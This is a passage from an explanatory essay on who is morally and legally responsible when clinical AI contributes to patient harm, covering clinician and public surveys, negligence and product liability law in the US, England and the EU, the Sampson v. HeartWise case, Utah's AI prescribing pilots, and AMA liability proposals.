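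Radiologists seem to be divided. *Radiologist burnout* describes a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Those who expected the radiologist to be held liable did not necessarily favour it, since a radiologist could easily expect liability and think it unfair.

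### When the clinician never saw the decision

All of these clinicians had at least some part in the decision. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians, about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician checking each one. Support was very low, at only 23.5% even for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

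Respondents then read four versions of a case in which the AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction to the drug. In two versions the AI acted without consulting the clinician. In the other two it reported its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient separately, from 0 to 5.

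LaRocco and colleagues found that respondents held the three organisations more responsible, on average, than the two individuals, the clinician and the patient, in every version. The average for individuals understates how responsible respondents held the clinician, because it includes the patient, whom they held least responsible throughout even though the patient had consented to the use of AI. The gap between organisations and individuals narrowed when the AI had referred an uncertain case to the clinician, as we would expect if respondents thought that knowledge and control matter.

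The researchers conclude that clinicians will accept more responsibility if the system shows its confidence level. The study's design makes this hard to establish, because the clinicians who saw the confidence level also had the chance to stop the prescription. The two referred cases allow a cleaner comparison because they differed only in the AI's confidence. Respondents held the clinician slightly less responsible, by 0.16 points, for agreeing with a confident AI than with an uncertain one. If other clinicians feel the same way, they will hold the deferential radiologist slightly less responsible because his system was highly confident.

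When the AI had acted alone, respondents blamed the organisation behind it more if the AI had been confident and wrong, rating it 0.29 points higher. They apparently thought it worse to sell a system that does not detect its own mistakes than one that at least signals uncertainty.

Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and they had a personal interest in who was held responsible. One wrote that if clinicians bore any responsibility, "then I would never want to use AI". Patients might have rated the same cases differently.

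### Do people blame the AI itself?

None of these surveys gave respondents the option of blaming the software, but some people do blame it when researchers include it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on harmful decisions by AI systems in general. They asked about the AI, its developers and its users, and let participants decide what "blame" meant.

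Participants blamed developers and users heavily. Unfair decisions mainly increased blame for developers, while harmful ones mainly increased blame for users. Neither unfairness nor harm had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought so blamed the AI as much as the humans, and the rest did not blame it. This last finding is less secure than the others because it comes from an explanation the researchers looked for in participants' written reasons, after they had tried and failed to change how autonomous participants thought the AI was.

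Ryan argues that AI is not an appropriate subject of blame, and many of these participants evidently agreed. He worries that those who disagree will let the people behind the AI escape blame. Lima and colleagues share the concern that AI could become a "responsibility shield", absorbing blame that belongs to humans. They cite an earlier experiment in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. In their own studies, though, simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed anyone. When an explanation showed that the AI had discriminated by race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more.

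So people can blame a machine without excusing anybody, perhaps because they do not treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. The hospital experiments also suggest this. Participants held the hospital most responsible when the AI had acted alone or nearly alone. We would expect the opposite if the software were taking the hospital's place. However, no one in these studies heard a hospital or company blame the AI, and such a statement might deflect blame better than the mere presence of AI. Testing this would take a direct experiment, as it would for the word "trustworthy".

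### Are they blaming the right people?

Most people blame the clinician, but this does not show that the clinician deserves it. In all of these experiments, participants knew that the patient had been harmed, and when the AI had flagged the bleed, they also knew that it was right. The radiologist knew neither of these things when he made his decision. None of the experiments included a version in which he made the same decision and the patient was unharmed, so it is unclear how much participants were judging his conduct and how much they were judging his bad luck.

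People may also misjudge who was supposed to do what. When Benda and colleagues asked who had checked that a hospital's new diagnostic program was safe, 46% said the company that made it, 27% the mental health professional and only 15% the hospital or clinic. People who do not know that hospitals have a duty to validate what they buy have little reason to blame a hospital for failing to do so. To them, the professional, whom the patient has met, is a much more obvious target.

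The same survey also let people answer that no one was responsible. Only one person in 500 did so for the general case of a medical error. In a more detailed case, a doctor followed a program's wrong suggestion about a sleeping disorder, and the patient suffered side effects from unnecessary medication. For this case, 19 people (4%) said that no one was to blame. These answers suggest that ordinary people see far fewer responsibility gaps than Matthias did.

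But the researchers did not tell respondents whether the professional had been careful, and people who hear only about an error and an injury may reasonably suspect that somebody was careless. To learn whether people would accept that a death was nobody's fault, researchers would have to tell them that the radiologist, the hospital and the developer had all taken proper care. Dina and colleagues plan to test this in part by asking roughly 300 Romanian adults to rate how responsible the surgeon, the hospital and the developer are for errors in facial surgery planned with increasingly autonomous AI. "Unavoidable medical uncertainty" will be a fourth possible answer. As of September 2026, they had not begun collecting data.

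## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed?

Survey respondents can blame anyone, but a court can make someone pay only if the patient or the family proves a recognised legal claim. The court does not have to decide who deserves the blame. Because the radiologist's patient died, the family would be the ones to sue, and they could claim that the radiologist was negligent, that the hospital is liable for his negligence or was negligent itself, or that the developer sold a defective product.

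*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) describes the case law on liability for harm caused by clinical AI as limited. The report came out of a meeting of clinicians, companies, regulators, insurers and lawyers organised by the medical journal *JAMA*. For now, courts have to use rules they developed for doctors' mistakes and faulty goods.

### Negligence by the radiologist

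To win a negligence claim, the family must show that the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Nobody would dispute the duty. Whether he breached it depends on what a competent radiologist would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined how an AI's advice affects doctors' liability in the United States. Price and colleagues (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, develop the analysis with an invented case. A doctor is treating a patient with chronic migraines. The usual drug has moderate side effects. A newer drug, approved for cancer patients, might work much better but can have severe side effects, so doctors are discouraged from using it for migraines. The hospital's software recommends one of the two. If the patient then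 comes to harm, the doctor's position is roughly this:

| Software recommended | Doctor prescribed | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual drug, correctly | New drug | Yes |
| Usual drug, wrongly | Usual drug | No |
| New drug, correctly | Usual drug | No |
| New drug, wrongly | New drug | Yes |

Doctors risk liability only when they depart from the usual care, whatever the software advised. Price and colleagues point out that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients lose the benefit whenever an unusual recommendation is the better one.

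They expect the last two rows to change if following AI becomes accepted practice, but not at the same speed. American courts usually protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, even an old-fashioned minority. That rule could soon protect doctors who follow AI advice that turns out to be wrong, and it will go on protecting doctors who ignore good advice. (Mock jurors already seem fairly lenient towards doctors who follow unusual AI advice.)

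If radiologists normally recommend a biopsy when they suspect cancer, the radiologist's case resembles the last row. The "benign" result led him away from the usual care, and he would probably be liable. If most radiologists now defer to such a system, he gave the usual care. Each side would call radiologists as expert witnesses to testify about which practice is usual.

The doctor would have a slightly stronger defence in England. Under the Bolam test, set out in a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Since the Bolitho case in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis, which means the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits.

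So the radiologist would need to find responsible colleagues who would also have skipped the biopsy, and those colleagues would need a good reason. "The system is usually right" might not be enough. In the earlier invented example, the system was right 95% of the time when it cleared a scan that worried the radiologist, but a breast biopsy was still justified. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), English courts have been willing to find a failure to refer a patient illogical even when serious harm was unlikely.

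Berz mainly asks whether doctors must follow a system that is more accurate than they are. English law currently imposes no general duty to do so, and she argues that accuracy alone should not create one, because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. She would require a doctor to follow a system, or explain why not, only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues guidance on treatments for the National Health Service) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system made its recommendation.

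She also considers a case much like the radiologist's, in which a clinician uses an AI tool for the early detection of brain tumours, the tool misses one, and the clinician does not investigate further. Berz thinks that relying on an endorsed tool is reasonable at first sight, but that the clinician must still weigh the output against the other evidence, and may have a duty to investigate further if the possible harm is grave and nobody can see the reasons for the output.

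By that standard, the radiologist could well be liable. He had his own reading of the X-ray as other evidence, and the system could not explain why it disagreed. His record of being wrong in such disagreements would help his defence, but it does not explain why he asked nobody else. In *Adapting to the Future*, Quinn notes that under English law a doctor can meet the duty of care by seeking help from a knowledgeable senior colleague, and wonders whether consulting an AI could count too. An AI seems a poor substitute here, because a colleague could have asked the radiologist what worried him about the X-ray.

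### The hospital's liability

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it may be the family's simplest way to sue a defendant that can afford to pay damages. In the United States, however, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the family may have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as its own doctor and that the patient relied on this.

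Vicarious liability gives the family nothing if the radiologist acted reasonably, because it makes the hospital liable only for his negligence. Quinn discusses treating the software as the hospital's agent, so that the hospital would be liable for its errors as it is for a nurse's. This would not make the software responsible, since the hospital would pay. Berz doubts the comparison to a nurse, because AI systems are not employees, and distant companies design and control them.

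The family could instead argue that the hospital itself was careless. American hospitals must check that doctors are competent before admitting them to the medical staff, and typically review them every two years. Price and colleagues suggest that a patient might argue that hospitals have a similar duty for AI. Under that duty, the hospital would have to find out what errors the system had made elsewhere, who had certified it and how it would fit in with the staff, and then keep checking. They warn that courts may think this treats software too much like a person. They also doubt that courts will expect a hospital to supervise each output as it appears.

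An older case about jaw implants, *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, shows why courts hesitate to hold hospitals liable for products made by others. A New Mexico appeals court refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a defective design in implants from an outside manufacturer. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety, but worried that such a duty might be expensive and merely repeat the FDA's work with far fewer patients.

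Price and colleagues think these worries apply even more strongly to opaque AI, which hospitals lack the expertise to evaluate. Hospitals do lack the expertise to evaluate a neural network's inner workings, but they don't need it to follow up cases where their radiologists disagree with the classifier, and the FDA cannot do that follow-up for them.

The same AI system can perform well in one hospital and badly in another. This is one reason Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, want hospitals to be broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them, provided the hospitals have access to the information they need.

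### The developer's liability

A developer can be liable to a patient it has never dealt with. Price and colleagues imagine a Black cancer patient who receives the wrong dose because the developer trained its model mainly on data from white patients. To show negligence, the patient would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Under product liability law, American courts since the 1960s have held sellers liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products even if the sellers took all possible care. This looks like a good answer to the responsibility gap Matthias describes, because a patient could receive compensation even if nobody was to blame.

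The product must still have a defect, which may be a faulty design, a manufacturing fault, or inadequate instructions and warnings. A wrong output is not automatically a defect. The developer of the radiologist's system would say that it worked as described, and that one in 200 of its "benign" results was expected to be wrong. The family would have a better case if the training data included too few patients like theirs, or if the developer knew that the system performed badly on such patients and did not tell the hospital.

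Most American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to health care software and have tended to regard it as a service that supports the doctor, who makes the decision. This may be changing. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

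Federal law gives some developers another defence, because it bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that this blocks patients' claims about the safety of a device that has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. But in 1996 it had allowed claims about a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Nearly all AI devices have taken this second route, and Price and colleagues counted only three that had gone through premarket approval. Because most AI devices receive the lighter review, patients harmed by them are freer to sue.

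### What the family would have to prove

Even a strong claim can fail for lack of evidence. The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025) reports concerns from Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who worked on the *JAMA* report, that patients may struggle to get information about how a system works, propose a reasonable alternative design, and prove that the system caused the harm.

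Suppose the family sues the developer, and an expert describes a better design that would have caught 10 of the 50 cancers the existing system misses in every 10,000 "benign" results. That might persuade a court that the design was defective. But the family must also show that the defect probably caused this death, and on those figures there is only a 20% chance that the better design would have caught this tumour.

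They could do better by running the patient's X-ray through the improved version. Software has this advantage over human judgement, since a radiologist can't read the same scan again as if for the first time. But this test would require the original image, the exact version of the system that the hospital used, and probably the developer's training data. The developer has most of this and little reason to hand it over.

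In the claim against the radiologist, the question is instead whether a biopsy would have saved the patient. If 40 of 100 such patients survive when doctors find the tumour at that stage, the family cannot show that this patient would probably have lived. Some American states relax this requirement and compensate families for the lost chance of survival. Berz finds English judges generally reluctant to accept statistics as proof of what caused an individual injury.

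Opacity can protect a company from lawsuits. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the law professor Michelle Mello suggests that a poor but opaque model may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. If she is right, liability gives developers an incentive to keep their systems opaque.

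Courts can reduce that incentive by holding missing evidence against whoever should have kept it. Berz describes an English case in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. She argues that those who use an opaque system should not be allowed to hide behind its opacity, and that judges could treat a hospital in the same way if it failed to record an AI's output and how the doctor interpreted it.

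Whether a court will hold missing records against a hospital depends on a duty to keep them. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a missed cancer, which can easily take longer to come to light. By then the hospital could have lawfully deleted the log, and the family would find it harder to persuade a court to hold the missing log against the hospital.

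The defendants may also blame one another. The hospital could say that the classifier was defective, the developer could reply that the hospital used it on the wrong patients, and both could blame the radiologist's decision. Cohen adds that they may sue each other over who should pay, or may already have contracts that shift liability between them. Such a contract does not normally stop a patient from suing, because the patient never signed it. But it can affect the case if it determines who took on which task, as happened in Alabama.

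### Sampson v. HeartWise

According to Bettelheim, a licence protected the software developer from liability in the wrongful-death case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The outcome was more complicated, as shown in the state supreme court's May 2023 opinion, which Justia reproduces.

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the company's software. The resulting report classed his heart ultrasound measurements as "normal". According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed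 and died less than three weeks later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

One of the clinic's doctors testified that he did not believe the clinic had sent the ultrasound images to HeartWise, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. A cardiologist testifying for Sampson's widow said that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said explicitly that he was not criticising HeartWise.

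The trial court had dismissed all the widow's claims without a trial. The supreme court agreed about her negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because of the licence. The licence gave the clinic the final say over patients' care, so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the rules in its software, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. She also had not alleged in her complaint that HeartWise designed the programme negligently. Her accusations were really about medical care, and she accepted that Alabama's law on medical malpractice did not apply to HeartWise.

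So the licence did not give the company general immunity. If the widow had alleged and proved that the software's rules were wrong, the licence would have helped show that HeartWise was responsible for them.

HeartWise still faced the widow's fraud claim, which the court revived because there was enough evidence that statements on its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One judge disagreed, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" on a form that asked how he had heard of the clinic. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. The court did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud or been negligent.

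The company's promises about its product kept it in the lawsuit through the fraud claim, whereas Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility.

The case is also weak evidence about AI. The software compared measurements with "protocols" that a doctor at the University of Minnesota had developed, and reported whether each was normal. The widow's complaint mentions "proprietary algorithms", but the majority opinion never mentions machine learning. A program with written rules is much easier to examine in court than the radiologist's classifier, because an expert can read the rules and say whether they are wrong.

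### European law

The European Union is making product liability claims easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. A developer could therefore not argue that its classifier was only a service to the doctor.

The directive also addresses some problems of proof. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption in either case. It cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

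A classifier that misses one cancer in every 200 "benign" results is not necessarily defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide what that means for a system that misses fewer cancers than doctors do. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country removes this defence. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and they do not cover England.

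The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside this law in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts presume some of what claimants could not prove about an AI system, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. Berz points out that the proposal was based on the assumption that cases in which a clinician acts on an AI's advice pose no special difficulty. The directive would probably have done little for the radiologist's patient, since the radiologist made the final decision.

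His liability and the hospital's therefore still depend on national law. Berz thinks courts could partly replace the lost presumptions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence in a case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. She argues that patients likewise should not lose their cases because someone failed to keep the records the AI Act requires.

### When no clinician checks

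In all these cases, a doctor could have overruled the software. Utah is now testing systems that may act without one. Its pilot with Doctronic covers prescription renewals, and in October 2026 it began another with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

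A patient's legal position could change with each stage. If the 50th patient has a bad reaction, they can sue the physician who approved the prescription for negligence. A physician who reviews the 300th patient's prescription may be negligent for missing a mistake, but the patient may already have used the cream by then. A physician may never see the 5,000th patient's prescription. That patient could still argue that the company designed the system badly or that the weekly checks were too few, but would have no individual medical decision to challenge.

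The company may then have to take the doctor's place as the defendant. Digital Diagnostics, whose system diagnoses diabetic eye disease, has malpractice insurance, as Doctronic does, and accepts liability for injuries its system causes. Price and colleagues see this as a way for a company to show confidence in its product. It also gives an insurer reason to examine the system closely before covering it. But malpractice insurance does not settle what would count as malpractice by a program. A court could compare the program with a competent doctor, with other programs, or with what its makers promised.

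Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that hospitals and the companies that develop the most advanced models are in "a standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson said that liability in most states currently falls on those who provide the care, but that Utah was considering shared liability.

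It would be odd to make the hospital responsible for all of this. A hospital can decide which records an agent may open and which actions it may take, but it cannot retrain the model and may have no warning when a new version behaves differently. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance. Device makers oppose monitoring requirements that ignore a product's level of risk, and the American Medical Association wants new laws to protect physicians.

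The way liability is divided can also discourage hospitals from using AI that would prevent injuries. In an example from Price and colleagues, doctors, a hospital and developers share the cost of 150 injuries equally, so each bears the cost of 50. AI then reduces the number of injuries, but the hospital has to take over the doctors' share. If injuries fall by 60%, to 60, the hospital bears the cost of 40 and is better off. If they fall by 40%, to 90, it bears the cost of 60 and is worse off. A hospital that expected the second result might refuse to use the AI, even though it would prevent 60 injuries.

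### What money does not settle

If the family accepts a large sum from the radiologist's hospital, they may still not learn why he skipped the biopsy, or how often the system had been wrong when he and his colleagues disagreed with it. Strict liability could make this worse, because a developer that must pay regardless of fault has no need to discuss how carefully it tested the system.

A trial does not guarantee an explanation. More than seven years after Joshua Sampson died, the Alabama Supreme Court sent his widow's case back, and no court had yet decided whether anyone had been negligent. If she wins, the damages will not be meant to compensate her, because Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, even when negligence caused it.

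Lawsuits can also discourage apologies. A radiologist may worry that the family's lawyer will treat "I'm sorry" as an admission of fault, although many American states exclude at least some expressions of sympathy from evidence. Courts rarely order anyone to apologise, and most families would not value a forced apology much.

Having to pay may persuade a developer to improve its system or a hospital to change its rules on biopsies, but other hospitals that use the same classifier may not hear about the failure. They would need to know which version failed, on what kind of patient, and what the doctor had seen on the scan. Mello advises hospitals to protect themselves against lawsuits by recording the exact version of each tool they use. Warning other hospitals would also require these records.

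## How could responsibility be settled before harm occurs?

The family of the radiologist's patient would be better off if everyone had known before the scan who would investigate a missed cancer, who would talk to the family and who would pay. Some philosophers think the people who build and use clinical AI should volunteer for these duties. Doctors' groups and economists focus more on assigning them through laws and contracts.

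### Taking responsibility by saying so

Some obligations exist only because someone took them on. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, you owe him help that you may not have owed him before. Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be a similar power, letting people make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they will answer for it.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had gone further in 2015, suggesting that a senior military officer could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so the offer can't make the officer blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, and if she did do something wrong, she is blameworthy without it. He therefore argues that a person can take on only answerability in this way, which can also bring duties to apologise and to try to prevent a recurrence.

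Kiener argues for this by looking at what promises do for the people who receive them. If you promise a friend something, he can hold you to it or release you, so he gains some control over what you owe him. Kiener thinks injured people have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, not just happen to give one, and they want to decide for themselves when that person has done enough. If nobody is already answerable, they can get this only from someone who volunteers to be.

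According to Kiener, only people involved in developing or using the system can volunteer to take responsibility. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the missed cancer at the funeral would insult the family.

On Kiener's own account, the radiologist is already answerable for the death. The power to take responsibility by declaration would be more useful to the developer's engineers, or to the manager who bought the system, since it is less clear what they owe this patient. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, the family could still learn from a declaration which of the many responsible people will deal with them.

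### Sharing the gaps

Lang and colleagues build on Kiener's idea but want several parties to take responsibility together. Of the four gaps they found in the radiologist's case, clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for the explanatory gap and the retrospective accountability gap, and developers would take responsibility for the anticipatory gap and the corrective gap. This division follows duties each side already has, since developers ordinarily find and fix defects, while clinicians obtain consent and admit mistakes.

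The developer would keep studying the system's errors and retraining it. The hospital might help to cover the family's losses even if it did not consider the error malpractice. The radiologist would apologise. Lang and colleagues address his speech to the patient, but to the family he might say something like this:

> I thought your father's tumour might be cancer. Our software classified it as benign, and it had been right before when I disagreed with it, so I followed it and did not recommend a biopsy. That was my decision, and I am sorry. I can't tell you why the software was wrong. The hospital is investigating, and I will tell the investigators everything I have told you.

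Lang and colleagues point out that people sometimes say "it was my fault" to settle a dispute, without being convinced it was. The radiologist should not do this, because the family would take it as a statement about what happened, and if he had not been careless, it would be false. It might also stop them from asking about the hospital's part in the death. He can offer to answer for the death without misleading anyone.

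### Is it wrong to refuse?

Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to explain why anyone should take on this responsibility. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty requires, like giving a kidney to a stranger. You may normally decline to do such a thing, but in Cohen's forced cases declining is wrong, although you are not to blame for it. Doing the act is still especially praiseworthy.

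Lang and colleagues think it is wrong to refuse to take responsibility for an AI system's error, because everyone involved chose the system. Those people knew, or should have known, that it would make some errors nobody could predict or explain, and they accepted this for its benefits. Lang and colleagues also think that developers who refuse will grow careless about the people their products affect, and that clinicians who refuse will start to approve the output without checking it. But they consider refusing blameless, because nobody could have known about or controlled the error.

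That last step seems mistaken. The radiologist's ignorance may excuse the missed cancer, but not a refusal to meet the family a month later, when he knows what happened and can easily agree to see them. If refusing is wrong, he is to blame for it. Cohen's idea would fit better if taking responsibility demanded a heroic sacrifice, such as the radiologist paying the family out of his own savings. An honest conversation is not heroic, so much of what Lang and colleagues ask for looks like an ordinary duty, which makes their practical proposal easier to defend.

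The arrangement may still be unfair to the radiologist. If he ought to defer to a more accurate system, holding him responsible for its errors seems harsh. Lang and colleagues reply that these situations are harsh by nature, and that sharing the responsibility lightens his part. But the developer's part is mostly technical work, while the radiologist must face a grieving family. If he is the only person they meet, they may blame him for everything, as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone suggests. The hospital could at least send its medical director with him to see the family.

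A doctor who apologizes risks having the apology used in a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues answer that a system that reduces errors should also reduce lawsuits. That may be true for doctors as a group, but it will not console a doctor whose apology is used against him in court.

A bigger weakness is that any party can refuse. If the developer declines to investigate the missed cancer, the radiologist and the hospital cannot retrain the system themselves, and other hospitals will keep using the same version. Kiener accepts that people may not use a voluntary power, and suggests making answerability a condition of holding certain positions. A hospital could do something similar by buying only from developers that agree in writing to investigate every reported death and send the family their findings. Such a contract would offer some protection even if the developer lacked the trustworthiness that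 Ryan wants from the organisations behind AI.

Professional codes could set conditions for clinicians' use of AI. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) note that the codes of the main British health care regulators did not mention AI. They asked 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals, what guidance should contain. Respondents thought that professionals must be able to justify using AI, though one said this applied if they had a choice about using it. That condition is reasonable, because a clinician who had no choice can hardly be expected to justify using the system. Another respondent wanted "a paper trail documenting the reasoning behind each decision". The survey was a small pilot that recruited through social media and existing networks, so it does not show what the public thinks.

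### What American doctors want

In 2018 the AMA adopted a policy to "explore the legal implications of health care AI", which an AMA resolution reprinted in 2026. By this autumn the AMA was lobbying about liability and had specific demands.

In late October the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that followed its earlier guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. The AMA presented it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organisations, and also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses require a customer to reimburse the vendor for the cost of certain claims.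 If a family won $1 million from a developer and the hospital had signed a broad enough clause, the hospital would end up paying, and the developer would have less reason to fix its product.

In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Claims would go to manufacturers and vendors instead of becoming malpractice suits against the physician. Where an organisation requires a particular product, the AMA wants the hospitals, health systems, insurers or technology vendors involved to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

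The insurance requirement seems sensible, because a small company might otherwise go bankrupt before paying anyone. Disclosure would help too, provided it covered performance in different groups of patients. The protection for physicians is harder to assess. It would benefit the AMA's members, but the AMA also says, in a document on the White House's AI action plan, that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. If a system misses fewer cancers than doctors do, that hesitation could harm patients.

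But the radiologist's protection depends on who decides what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions tell clinicians to check every output independently, the developer could argue that the radiologist did not use the system as intended when he deferred to it. He would then lose his protection.

The rule about required use has a similar weakness. A hospital could tell its radiologists that the system was optional but give them too little time to work without it. A court would have to look at how the department worked in practice, not just the hospital's written policy.

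Patients could also be left with no one to sue. If the law protected the radiologist, and the developer showed that it had disclosed the error rate and that its product had no defect, the family might get nothing. Protecting physicians would then have widened the responsibility gap. To avoid this, a law would have to give the family another source of compensation before taking away their claim against the radiologist.

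Hospitals and device makers have expressed their own priorities mainly in the debate over how the FDA should oversee AI, not in direct reply to the AMA. Hospitals want to leave the monitoring to developers, arguing that flaws in an opaque system are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that ignores a product's risk and wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. Both groups would save money if somebody else did the monitoring, but both also have a point, since hospitals cannot inspect a developer's model, and a program that schedules appointments does not need the same scrutiny as one that rules out tumours.

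### Liability that depends on the AI's role

A July 2026 proposal in *Nature* was to stage liability according to the AI's role in care. This is appealing because clinical AI systems do very different jobs. If a classifier only gives a second opinion after a radiologist has read the scan, it makes sense for the radiologist and the hospital to carry most of the liability. If the classifier instead removes apparently normal scans before any radiologist sees them, it has replaced the radiologist's decision for those patients, so most of the liability should fall on the developer and on the hospital that chose to use it this way.

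A system's official description may not reveal its role. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites radiology research suggesting that doctors judge most independently when the AI reads the scan second, and are less likely to depart from its output when it reads first or filters the images. The same software could therefore belong to different stages in two hospitals, depending on how each set it up.

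Staging would probably not help the deferential radiologist much, because his system was assistive. It would help more with systems like those in the Utah pilots, where a physician may never see a prescription. But a company could try to stay in a lower stage by paying a physician to glance at hundreds of outputs an hour. The rules would have to include a test of whether the physician had a realistic chance of catching an error.

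### How liability changes what doctors do

Wei and colleagues also use a simple model to show how liability might affect whether a doctor follows an AI system. They first imagine an "Oracle", which gives an answer without reasons. The Oracle is right with probability *p*, and full liability would cost the doctor *L*. The doctor pays nothing for following a correct answer or overriding a wrong one. If he overrides a correct answer, he pays *L*. If he follows a wrong one, he may share the liability with the manufacturer, so he pays only a fraction *s* of *L*.

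His expected liability is (1 − *p*)*sL* if he follows the Oracle and *pL* if he overrides it, so following gives the lower figure whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). If he expects to bear half of the liability for following a wrong answer, he protects himself best by following any Oracle that is right more than a third of the time. If he expects to bear a quarter, that threshold falls to a fifth.

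The AMA's proposed protection could reduce *s* to zero. A doctor who cared only about liability would then follow the Oracle however inaccurate it was. Regulators would presumably keep such a system off the market, but the doctor would have the same incentive to follow a usually accurate system when he had good reason to think it was wrong about one patient. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves by agreeing with a machine. A law could reduce the problem by also protecting doctors who override the system and record a good reason. An earlier AMA brief on state policy raises the question of liability for the "use or non-use" of AI.

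Wei and colleagues then imagine an "AI Colleague", which explains its answers well enough for a doctor to check them. The doctor is now fully liable for following a wrong answer, because he could have spotted the mistake. They rate the doctor's diligence, *k*, and the system's explainability, *E*, from 0 to 1, and calculate when checking the answers becomes safer for him than always agreeing. This happens once *k* exceeds

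(1 − *pE*) / [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*].

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the threshold falls from about 0.81 when *E* is 0.5 to 0.5 when the system is fully explainable. Better explanations therefore make checking worthwhile for less diligent doctors.

In the model, a doctor can't catch any errors if the system gives no explanation. That assumption is too pessimistic, because the radiologist suspected cancer from the X-ray itself.

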